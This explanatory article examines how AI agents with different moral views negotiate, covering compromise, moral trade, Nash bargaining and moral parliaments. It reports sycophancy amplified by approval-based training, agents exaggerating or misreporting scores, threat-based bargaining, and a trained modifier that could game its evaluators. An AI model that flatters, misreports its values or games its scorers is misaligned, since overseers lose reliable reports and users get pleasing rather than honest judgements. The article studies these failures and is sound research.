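# Negotiation between AI agents with different ethical values, and its dependence on training

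## Moral disagreement, negotiation and how AI agents come by values

In negotiation between AI agents with different ethical values, several AI systems, each representing a different moral view, try to reach a joint decision on a moral question. An agent here is an AI system that acts or speaks for itself in an exchange with others. A moral view is a set of principles or priorities that the agent uses to rank actions or outcomes as better or worse. The idea draws on political theory, which has long studied how people who disagree about right and wrong can make decisions together, and on recent computer science research in which AI systems talk, argue and bargain with one another. The value of an agreement between such agents depends on what led them to it, which is hard to judge from the wording alone.

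Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, presented members of the public with a case in which a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who have virtually no chance of surviving without it. Suppose the hospital consults two AI agents, one instructed to save as many years of life as possible and the other to treat patients equally. Suppose also that one patient is 30, has a 50% chance of recovering on the ventilator, and would then live about 50 more years, while the other is 70, has an 80% chance, and would live about 12 more. The first agent recommends the younger patient, whose expected gain is 25 years (0.5 × 50), compared with 9.6 for the older patient (0.8 × 12). The second recommends a coin toss because, as Keßler and Krumpal note, strict equal treatment amounts to random choice. An agent instructed to save the most lives,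 which sounds similar to saving the most years of life, would recommend the older patient, who is more likely to recover.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Two agents with the same ethical values can still disagree about who should get the ventilator. Suppose both aim to save the most life-years, but one puts the younger patient's chance of survival at 50% and the other at 10%. The second agent calculates 5 expected years for the younger patient, fewer than the older patient's 9.6, and so recommends the older. A more accurate prognosis would end the dispute. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, notes that people often take opposite sides on the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Agents that both value equal treatment can have the same kind of disagreement, since one might favour a lottery and the other a queue. According to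 *Beyond Individual Triage*, which deals with sharing ventilators between regions, a queue matches a lottery only if every region is equally likely to need the machines first, which is unlikely because their populations differ.

The dispute between the life-years agent and the equal-treatment agent is different because it persists even when both have the same charts and the same prognosis. Tersman calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances, where nobody lacks evidence, is biased or reasons badly. How much human disagreement is radical is disputed. Moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral truths, tend to attribute much of human moral disagreement to missing facts, self-interest, prejudice or too little reflection. With artificial agents, the designer can stipulate a difference in moral views, and then no evidence about the patients will remove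 it unless something in the exchange changes those views.

Philosophers also disagree about what moral disagreement is. Some think the parties hold incompatible beliefs, at most one of which is true. Others think they have something more like desires that cannot all be satisfied. Persuasion seems the natural aim of an exchange on the first view, and a deal on the second, though people with incompatible beliefs often make deals too.

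### What a recorded "yes" can mean

Suppose the two agents exchange messages, and the log ends with both accepting a weighted lottery that gives the younger patient a 70% chance and the older patient a 30% chance. At least three different histories could have produced this log.

In the first case, the equal-treatment agent has come to judge that remaining years of life should count for something, and the life-years agent has come to judge that everyone should have some chance. Each would now choose the weighted lottery if it were deciding alone. This is convergence, in which the parties agree because they have come to hold the same moral judgement.

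In the second case, neither agent has changed its judgement. The life-years agent still ranks giving the younger patient the machine outright above the lottery, which lowers the expected gain from 25 years to about 20. The equal-treatment agent still ranks an even coin toss highest. Both accept the lottery because it is a mutual gain, an outcome that every party ranks above the fallback. The fallback is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which here is an idle machine and two deaths. This is a compromise, in which the parties agree on an action while their moral views stay different. *Justice, Peace and Compromise* (Zanetti, 2011) describes the situation in much the same way, as one where each party keeps its own judgement while a decision cannot wait.

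If the hospital instead has a standing rule that deadlocks go to an even coin toss, the equal-treatment agent gains nothing by accepting 70 to 30, because its favourite outcome is already the fallback. The words in the log are the same as before, but if no argument has changed the agent's judgement either, its "yes" is now acquiescence: agreement in which a party gives way without being persuaded or gaining anything.

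*The limits of compromise* (Wendt 2024) draws a distinction that helps to separate these cases. A party to a compromise first ranks the proposals on their merits, which Wendt calls the fundamental evaluation. It then takes the other party's disagreement into account and arrives at an all-things-considered ranking, which may differ from the first. In these terms, convergence changes the fundamental ranking, while compromise changes only the all-things-considered one. In acquiescence, neither ranking supports the "yes". Wendt also argues that ordinary moral prohibitions, such as those on lying or killing, belong to the fundamental evaluation and can rule out a proposal before any weighing of advantages and disadvantages. If the second agent's view flatly forbids sorting patients by age, we should expect it to refuse the weighted lottery, even when refusing has drawbacks. Wendt allows, though,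 that such prohibitions may be overridden when enough is at stake.

Parties sometimes deliberately obscure whether they still disagree. *Moral Compromise* (2012) separates moral compromise with public agreement from moral compromise with public disagreement, and an onlooker who hears only the public statement could easily mistake the former for convergence. In other cases, the parties agree because their views overlapped from the start, not because of the exchange. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* points out that many ethical theories accept, for different reasons, that one should save the greater number when lifesaving resources run short. A utilitarian, who judges acts by total welfare, counts each person equally and adds up the total. The non-utilitarian philosopher Frances Kamm argues that tossing a coin between one person and many would treat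 the many as if they were a single person. Two agents built on these theories would agree on this principle before negotiating.

### Negotiation, deliberation and voting

In a report on political deadlock, a task force of the American Political Science Association defines negotiation as making and answering claims, arguments and proposals in order to reach a binding agreement that all sides can accept. This ranges from deliberation, in which the parties give each other reasons and are willing to be persuaded, to bargaining, in which they trade one thing for another and each tries to give little and get much. Most real negotiations mix the two, which matters for AI agents because an agent can attach a moral argument to what is really an offer. Here, "negotiation" is used more narrowly to mean offers and concessions, and "deliberation" to mean the exchange of reasons.

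Offers can succeed only where there is a zone of possible agreement, a range of outcomes that every party prefers to no deal. The task force's example is a house that the owner would sell for anything above $500,000 and a buyer would buy for anything below $600,000. Every price in between benefits both, but within that range each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. If a ventilator would go unused without a deal, lotteries that give the younger patient a 50% to 100% chance of getting it form a similar zone. Bargaining theory addresses which point in the zone is fair. When one side uses greater power or a bluff to take the whole benefit, the task force says the other side capitulates, which is close to acquiescence. Sometimes neither side has to concede anything, for example when a neighbouring hospital has a spare ventilator and both patients can get one.

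Whether a party has gained depends on the baseline. The task force measures gains against the status quo, because a stronger party might first worsen the other's alternatives and then offer a "gain" over them. Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, uses each side's best alternative to an agreement, which is the more usual baseline in negotiation theory. She places deliberation, negotiation and voting roughly in sequence. A group first talks to find out where its members agree and where they conflict, then negotiates over the remaining conflicts, and votes when talking cannot bring agreement. A vote requires only that members accept the rule for counting, not that they are persuaded or that everyone gains. Mansbridge prefers voting to consensus procedures when those procedures in practice produce conformity, meaning that people adopt a position because others have expressed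 it.

The protocol of such an exchange is the set of rules for who speaks when, who proposes, who sees what and how a decision is made. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) provides an early, simple protocol for language models. Each agent fills in a form with its resources, its goal, its reasoning, a message and a proposed trade. The software hides the reasoning from the other agent, which can accept the trade or make a counter-offer. The game ends at the first acceptance or after a set number of turns.

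### How an agent comes by a moral view

Older software agents ran on rules that people wrote by hand. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe a design with a store of facts and "if–then" rules, and a separate program that draws conclusions from them. MYCIN, a system from this tradition, diagnosed blood infections. A moral view in this form might include the rule "if two patients need one machine, hold a lottery". Anyone can read the rule, change it and trace which rules led to a decision. But such systems are brittle because they give no answer when no rule covers a case.

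Most current agents run on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. What the model has learned about medicine or fairness is spread across those numbers, so nobody can look up how it will handle triage as they could look up a written rule.

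The quick way to give such a model a moral view is to describe a persona, meaning a role and a set of values, in its written instructions. This doesn't change the model itself. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) uses personas to debate medical dilemmas. Each persona has a core principle, the theory behind it, characteristic questions, criteria for deciding, a style of argument and a list of lines of reasoning that the character would avoid or oppose. One is a consequentialist concerned with the total number of lives or healthy years saved, and another is a deontologist concerned with universal duties. The same underlying model plays all of them.

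A persona lasts only while its instructions are in the model's context. In a made-up example from Bădică and colleagues, a model told in a prompt that Google has a new chief executive will write that person a welcome letter, but the news will not carry over to the next user's session. Fine-tuning does carry over, because it is further training that changes the model's parameters. Developers may fine-tune on examples, such as a thousand triage cases with the answers an egalitarian would give, or use reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward becomes more likely.

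In practice, developers and researchers combine these methods. OpenAI starts from the written principles in its Model Spec and also uses feedback from users to teach its models how to apply them, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A researcher who then adds an egalitarian persona is adding it to a model that already has habits, and if the other agent in the negotiation runs on the same model, it has those habits too.

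### Training on approval

One widespread kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that people approve of. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer *y* to answer *z* is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y)−r(z))), so a one-point lead means that about 73% prefer *y*. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with the user half the time, and agreeing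 answers all score one point more than disagreeing ones. After training, it will agree about 73% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 2.

The extra reward for agreement comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour the answer that feels more supportive or saves the user's face, or may simply share the user's mistake. Training amplifies whatever bias the raters have, though there is little to amplify where the model's answers already fell almost entirely on one side. By extrapolation, moral dilemmas would seem especially susceptible, because a model may go either way on them. But the work concerns sycophancy in the sense of endorsing a human user's false belief, and its theory assumes unlimited data. It therefore gives only a reason to suspect a similar effect between two agents disputing over a ventilator.

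The problem occurred in a product when OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal.

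Developers can also replace the raters with written rules or a judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' outputs. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a point in favour of this, since it avoids inheriting the raters' bias. But the rules may be badly written and the judge model may itself be biased, and training will amplify those flaws just as readily.

### Where an agreement can go wrong

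An agent may fail to express the moral view it was given. Fidelity is how closely an agent's conduct matches that view. Bianchi and colleagues found a clear case of low fidelity in a price game. They told GPT-3.5, now an old model, to sell an object for as much as possible, and mentioned that the object had cost 40 units to make. In some games the model treated selling at 40 as its goal, though the record of such a game looks like an ordinary sale. Low fidelity would be harder to catch in an agent that is supposed to argue for saving the most life-years but drifts into arguing for the sickest patient, because its arguments might still be good.

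Representing a view faithfully does not help if the view is wrong. Value mis-specification is a gap between the values designers meant an agent to pursue and those its instructions or reward express. If a hospital wants to save lives but writes "life-years" in its agent's instructions, the agent will argue competently and faithfully for the wrong patient. Mis-specifying equal treatment can cause a worse problem. Keßler and Krumpal mention, following the political theorist Jon Elster, that giving the ventilator to nobody achieves strict equality. An agent whose reward depends only on the gap between the two patients' chances would rate leaving the ventilator unused as highly as tossing a coin for it. It would then have no reason to concede anything to avoid a deadlock, so the mistake would strengthen its bargaining position.

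In the remaining failure, a learned habit of agreeing replaces weighing the issue. The agent may have the right instructions and state them well in its opening message, then give way just because the other side has spoken, without offering a new argument or better terms. A group of such agents will reach agreement quickly, and the result will tend to favour whichever agent is least inclined to yield. That agent may have a good case, or it may have strong inertia, the tendency to repeat its own earlier position. The protocol can produce a similar pattern even when agents lack this habit, for instance by giving one side the last proposal before a deadline. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by changing either the models or the protocol while keeping the other fixed.

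## Moral trade and the moral parliament

The two agents in the ventilator case could settle on a weighted lottery without either persuading the other, because both ranked it above an idle machine. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) makes the general case for such deals. Two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch can both gain by swapping, because their tastes differ. Ord calls a deal moral trade when the parties gain because their moral views differ, so that each party thinks afterwards that the world is better or that it has met its own obligations more fully.

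In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering the meat industry causes. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul makes a small sacrifice, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to such causes, roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. The agreement is a compromise, since neither adopts the other's view.

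People with opposite views on one issue can still trade if they agree about something else. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. They may still prefer this if each is somewhat overconfident about their own campaign. For example, if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, the two opposed donations are worth as much to each of them as a single $500 donation to their own side. Oxfam is then the better choice if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

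### Trust

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. One of the two forms of trust he distinguishes is factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Buying apples requires little of it because the greengrocer hands them over on the spot, but Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats for years. Friends may take each other's word. Strangers can inspect donation receipts and end the deal if they find a breach, or put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break their promise. Trust also depends on a party's moral view. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise makes a dependable partner, whereas Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism an agent should break the deal if it couldn't be enforced and breaking it wouldn't damage the agent's reputation.

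Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done its part without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the deal. Contracts don't help, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done in three years' time. Ord can only suggest keeping such deals short, perhaps to a year, and making them with friends or people of known good character.

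Attempts to organise moral trade on a larger scale have had mixed results. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites such as Nader Trader let a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state exchange votes with a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, though a federal appeals court later found the practice legal. In 2012, Repledge offered to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law.

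Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how the long-term future might turn out well, suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad and find far more worthwhile deals than people do. Iron-clad contracts would do much to solve the problem of factual trust. Counterfactual trust is harder, although a developer can in principle rerun an agent without the offer and see what it does, which is impossible with Paul. This test would not be conclusive if the agent had learned in training to withhold concessions that others might trade for.

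### Dividing the gains

Usually more than one deal would leave both sides better off, and Ord leaves the choice among them to bargaining theory. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) explores this choice with an example in which two factions race to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side rates complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with equal chances of winning, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

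The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots. Tomasik guesses that each side might value this deal at about 60. It works because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first, and each further bit of control is worth less to it. An agent for which each further bit is worth more would rather fight. If the value of a resource grows with the square of the amount, half the resource is worth a quarter as much as all of it, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth half as much.

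The best-known rule for choosing among such deals comes from the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option that maximises (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the values the two parties assign to the option and d₁ and d₂ are the values they assign to the fallback. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

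- No available option is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that would not have won changes nothing.
- Stretching or shifting one party's scale changes nothing.

Tomasik applies the rule to a case where the most the ecologists can get is 100 − w²/100, where w is what the welfarists get. With equal power, the product is largest when the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race, the fallback becomes 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and the bargain moves to about 34 and 88. The welfarists still do better than by fighting, but they get little more than half of what they got before, even though nobody has produced a new argument against them. Tomasik accepts that compromise weights parties by power and sees no way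 around it. With AI agents, whoever sets the fallback can decide much of the outcome before the agents start negotiating.

### Sums, products and misreported intensity

A common alternative to Nash's rule is to add up the parties' scores. The two methods can disagree, as in this made-up case:

| Option | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Gains over fallback | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 2 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
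| A | 10 | 3 | 13 | 8 and 1 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1 and 6 | 6 |

A has the highest sum and B has the highest product. (If the parties can also agree on lotteries, a one-in-six chance of A and otherwise B gives a slightly higher product, 16.3.) If the second party doubles all its numbers, including its fallback, the sums for A, B and C become 16, 18 and 19, so C wins. The products become 16, 32 and 12, so B still wins.

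This matters for AI agents because the size of their scores may have little to do with their moral views. One language model may give more extreme scores on a ten-point scale than another, or a developer may have written one agent's reward in larger units. Adding the scores gives such an agent more influence and gives every agent a reason to exaggerate. Multiplying removes the benefit of exaggeration only if the agent inflates all its values equally. Suppose the second party reports C honestly but lowers B to 3 and A to 2, the same as its fallback. The products for A, B and C are then 0, 4 and 6, so C wins. The second party could instead score all three options honestly but claim that its fallback is worth 5.5. That rules out A and gives C a product of 2.5 against 2 for B. An honest agent could cause the same errors by misjudging these values.

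Ignoring scale also has a drawback, because if the second party truly has twice as much at stake, the product does not reflect the difference. Kaczmarek and colleagues think this acceptable because they doubt that the stakes of different moral theories can be compared on a common scale.

### Threats and the choice of fallback

A party can also actually change the fallback. In the same example, suppose the first party can, without becoming worse off itself, commit to an act that would leave the second at −1 instead of 2 if the talks fail. The second party's gains rise to 4, 7 and 9 because they are now measured from a lower fallback. The products are 32, 28 and 9, so the rule selects A. The first party gets 10 instead of 6, and the second gets 3 instead of 6, even though the options haven't changed.

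In Forethought's moral version, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Even rare threats could do great damage if parties sometimes carry them out, especially on moral views that count bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. Forethought is unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. Forethought says it has not looked into threats closely and that little has been published about them, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

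Ord raises a milder form of the problem, in which someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they came to believe the offers made things worse. This seems right for voluntary payments, but the target of a threat can't withdraw in the same way.

Another defence is to measure gains against what each party would have done without negotiation. This is close to the status quo baseline that the American Political Science Association's task force preferred, and it would leave the second party's fallback at 2 in the example. But it requires establishing what the first party would have done, which again raises Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. The baseline also preserves any inequality that existed before the talks. Even a fair baseline doesn't help people whom the deal leaves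 out. Ord acknowledges that a trade can make things worse by the standards of people who had no part in it, though he expects the benefits to outsiders to outweigh this if people of all views take part.

### What people regard as a good compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer compromises that maximise the product or the sum of the groups' gains. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, made medical visits cheaper or lengthened lives. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal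 has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

When every outcome is 1, 51 or 101, the rules disagree in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. Moore and colleagues chose 18 scenarios where the rules disagree and 11 where they agree, and varied the visual aids. One chart showed the sum as an area, and another showed the product as a volume.

| Visual aid | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
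|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| No chart | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

Support for the product was strongest among people who saw the chart designed to display the sum, so the charts do not seem to have created the preference. The results without charts are harder to interpret, because when both rules favoured the same option, only 42% chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. This suggests that many people struggled with the bare numbers. The product also did better than both a sum with a penalty for inequality and a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group.

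This is good evidence about what onlookers find fair when they know every outcome, but weaker evidence about moral bargaining, because the groups differed in material benefits rather than moral views and all had the same fallback.

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, which did best but is now an old model, also preferred the product when the rules disagreed. But in the scenarios built from 1, 51 and 101 where the rules agreed, it chose the shared option more often than chance only when the prompt described the product. With randomly drawn numbers, it beat chance under every prompt. These uneven results make it hard to conclude that GPT-4 has a consistent idea of compromise, and they don't show how models behave when they bargain themselves.

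How often the rules disagree depends on the data. With outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101, they disagreed in 17% of scenarios. In the Moral Machine data, which concern dilemmas for self-driving cars, they disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases. In Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas and the values that bear on them, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%, although the paper reports 15%.

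### Bargaining within one decision-maker

A single person or system that is unsure which moral view is right can use the same methods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came up with the idea of a moral parliament, and Toby Newberry and Ord developed it in a 2021 report. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence, or degree of belief, in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. They expect the vote to be decided by proportional-chance voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives a majority a reason to make concessions to a minority, which it would not have under majority rule.

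Kaczmarek and colleagues instead model the theories as traders in a market. Each theory owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. If the theories don't agree on a trade, each spends its share as it sees fit. When the resource can't be split, each theory holds a lottery ticket that gives it a chance of making the decision equal to its share.

In one of their cases, a mine is flooding with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. The decision-maker is equally torn between a view on which all animals count the same and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Saving the giraffes is worth 10 on both views, while saving the canaries is worth 20 on the equal view and 5 on the unequal one. Tossing a coin to decide which view to follow has an expected value of 15 on the equal view and 7.5 on the unequal one. Blocking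 neither shaft saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, worth 18 and 9, so it is better than the coin toss on both views, although it is not the best option on either. (Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8, which lead to the same choice.)

The main alternative to bargaining is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score for an option by one's credence in that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. A theory with enormous stakes can then determine the choice even if one's credence in it is tiny. Suppose someone has a credence of one in 10,000 in a religion on which saving a soul is worth a million lives. A donation that would save either one life or one soul should then go to saving the soul, which has an expected value of 100 lives. In the market model, the religious theory is allotted only a ten-thousandth of the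 money, however high its stakes.

Bargaining can also give awkward results. Under the lottery version, someone who is 90% sure that it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. The three authors disagree about whether this is acceptable. They offer an alternative in which the decision-maker takes the option with the highest probability of winning the lottery, so the man would not be pushed.

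The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt raise a deeper objection, which they call the problem of small worlds: the verdict depends on which decisions the theories negotiate together. Suppose Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. Her utilitarian theory slightly favours killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Her common-sense theory strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Each theory gets 10 points if Jenny follows it on the decision where its preference is strong, and 1 point if she follows it on the other. If the two decisions are negotiated together, she will refuse to kill and will fund the work on extinction, so each theory gets 10 points. If she tosses a coin for each decision instead, each theory's expected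 score is 5.5.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be whatever plans the person can decide on at the time, which in Jenny's case includes both choices. That works well for Jenny, but the result then depends on the decision-maker's abilities. For AI agents, the result may depend on the protocol instead, because a protocol that presents one dilemma at a time rules out the exchanges that would reveal which issues matter most to each side.

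### Training the delegates

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes replacing the imagined delegates with AI systems that represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Each delegate has three models. A generator writes an answer to a moral question, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores every finished answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the delegate's theory. For each answer, the system multiplies each delegate's score by the credence in that delegate's theory and adds up the results. It then chooses the answer with the highest total.

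In one of the paper's examples, 20 people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist first proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on each person's stated calorie needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that people should be honest about those needs. The utilitarian's edit removes the equal shares, so the deontologist's evaluator is the only check on whether deontology would still accept the answer.

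Ouwerx and colleagues plan to train the generators and modifiers by reinforcement learning, with the evaluators supplying the reward. A generator earns reward when its own evaluator scores its answer highly. A modifier earns reward for how well its edit fits its own theory and for the edit's total score from all the evaluators. It also gets a bonus when its edit has the highest total, but only if its own evaluator scores the edit above a set threshold. This condition is meant to guard against acquiescence by discouraging a "people pleaser" that abandons its theory to win votes.

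The plan depends on the evaluators representing their theories correctly, because every other model learns from their scores. It also assumes that modifiers will satisfy the evaluators by finding real compromises, but the paper describes how a modifier might cheat, for instance by adding a sentence that calls the previous answer immoral and replaces it with another. A fixed threshold is also a poor substitute for a fallback, since it doesn't depend on what the delegate would get without a deal.

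The delegates are also supposed to bargain in the belief that proportional-chance voting will settle the matter, but the system actually uses a weighted sum. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 prevents any theory from assigning unlimited stakes to a decision, but an evaluator that often gives 0 or 1 will still have more influence than one that stays near 0.5.

Ouwerx and colleagues have so far tested only the evaluators, without changing any model's parameters. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers that people had scored for each theory. For example, the answer that lying is acceptable if it prevents greater harm scored 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers. Compared with versions that gave each answer a single moral score, the total squared error fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and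 from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT, an average reduction of 57.3%.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because a single number can't match three different targets and the single-score versions had no examples to learn from. The result suggests that language models can imitate people's scores for each theory, but it doesn't show whether trained delegates would compromise or learn to please the evaluators.

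### An option that every theory prefers can lose

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) shows that if the weights vary from one action to another, a weighted sum can fail to choose an option even when every theory ranks it first. The weights vary because a robot with little time may predict the consequences of one action well and those of another badly, so it should perhaps trust a consequentialist theory less when judging the second.

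In one example, a firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates consequences only in unusual cases, scores them 4 and 3. Both theories score the left room higher. For that room, the credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the context changes the credences to 0.13 and 0.87, which gives 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room. If it ignored context and used the same credences for both rooms, it would choose the left.

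Szabo and Modgil argue that this is not necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, because more women apply to departments that reject most applicants. But the comparison does not settle whether the robot should go right, because the result depends on where the two-level theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of its scores does not change the strength of its preference, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. Two agents negotiating on behalf of these theories would never choose the right room, because both would accept the left one immediately.

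## The Jiminy advisor: negotiating from written norms

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that handles moral disputes by comparing arguments built from written norms. Because the parties have no scores, problems of scale don't arise. The system, named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience, advises a device such as a smart speaker on behalf of everyone with a stake in how it behaves, typically the manufacturer, the user and the legal authorities. These stakeholders can't answer questions in real time, so each is represented by an avatar, a stored set of norms. Each stakeholder has one avatar and no votes are counted, unlike in the moral parliament, which seats delegates in proportion to credence.

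### Arguments and attacks

The method builds on abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It leaves aside the content of arguments and records only which ones attack which. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, an earlier version of the design, give the example of a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. There are five arguments about whether it should call the police:

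- Parents: no, because parents should deal with a child's bad behaviour once they know about it.
- Manufacturer: no, because the house should protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- Law: yes, because a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, and the police should know about illegal acts.
- Child: if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, nobody should infer that smoking it is illegal.
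- Sensors: the smoking is recreational.

The law's argument attacks the parents' and the manufacturer's, and they attack it in return. The child's argument also attacks the law's, and the sensors' argument attacks the child's.

A set of arguments can stand together if no member attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. A preferred extension is such a set that can't be enlarged. The sensors' argument has no attacker, so it belongs to every preferred extension and eliminates the child's argument. It can stand with either the law's argument, which attacks the other two back, or the parents' and manufacturer's arguments together. The system therefore has two preferred extensions with opposite recommendations, which is how it represents a moral dilemma. A more cautious standard, the grounded extension, would accept only the sensors' argument and leave the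 house without advice about the police.

The 2019 version chose between the two sets using a ranking of values with legality at the top, so the house called the police. This outcome also depended on the rule for comparing sets of values, since one of the paper's two rules favoured calling the police and the other left both sets tied.

### The smart speaker, stage by stage

The 2023 version ranks the stakeholders only if argument fails to settle the matter. In its main example, a smart speaker in Norway collects data on its users and finds signs of a danger that could cost many lives. The stakeholders have supplied six norms:

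- Law: a manufacturer's device should comply with the law.
- Law: a company doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
- Household: a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy.
- Household: a device that finds a grave threat to society should report it.
- Manufacturer: a device that finds such a threat should collect data without asking permission.
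- Manufacturer: being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The stakeholders also share a table of conflicts. Protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other, as do protecting privacy and collecting data without permission. Collecting data also attacks complying with the law, and protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat, but these two attacks go only one way.

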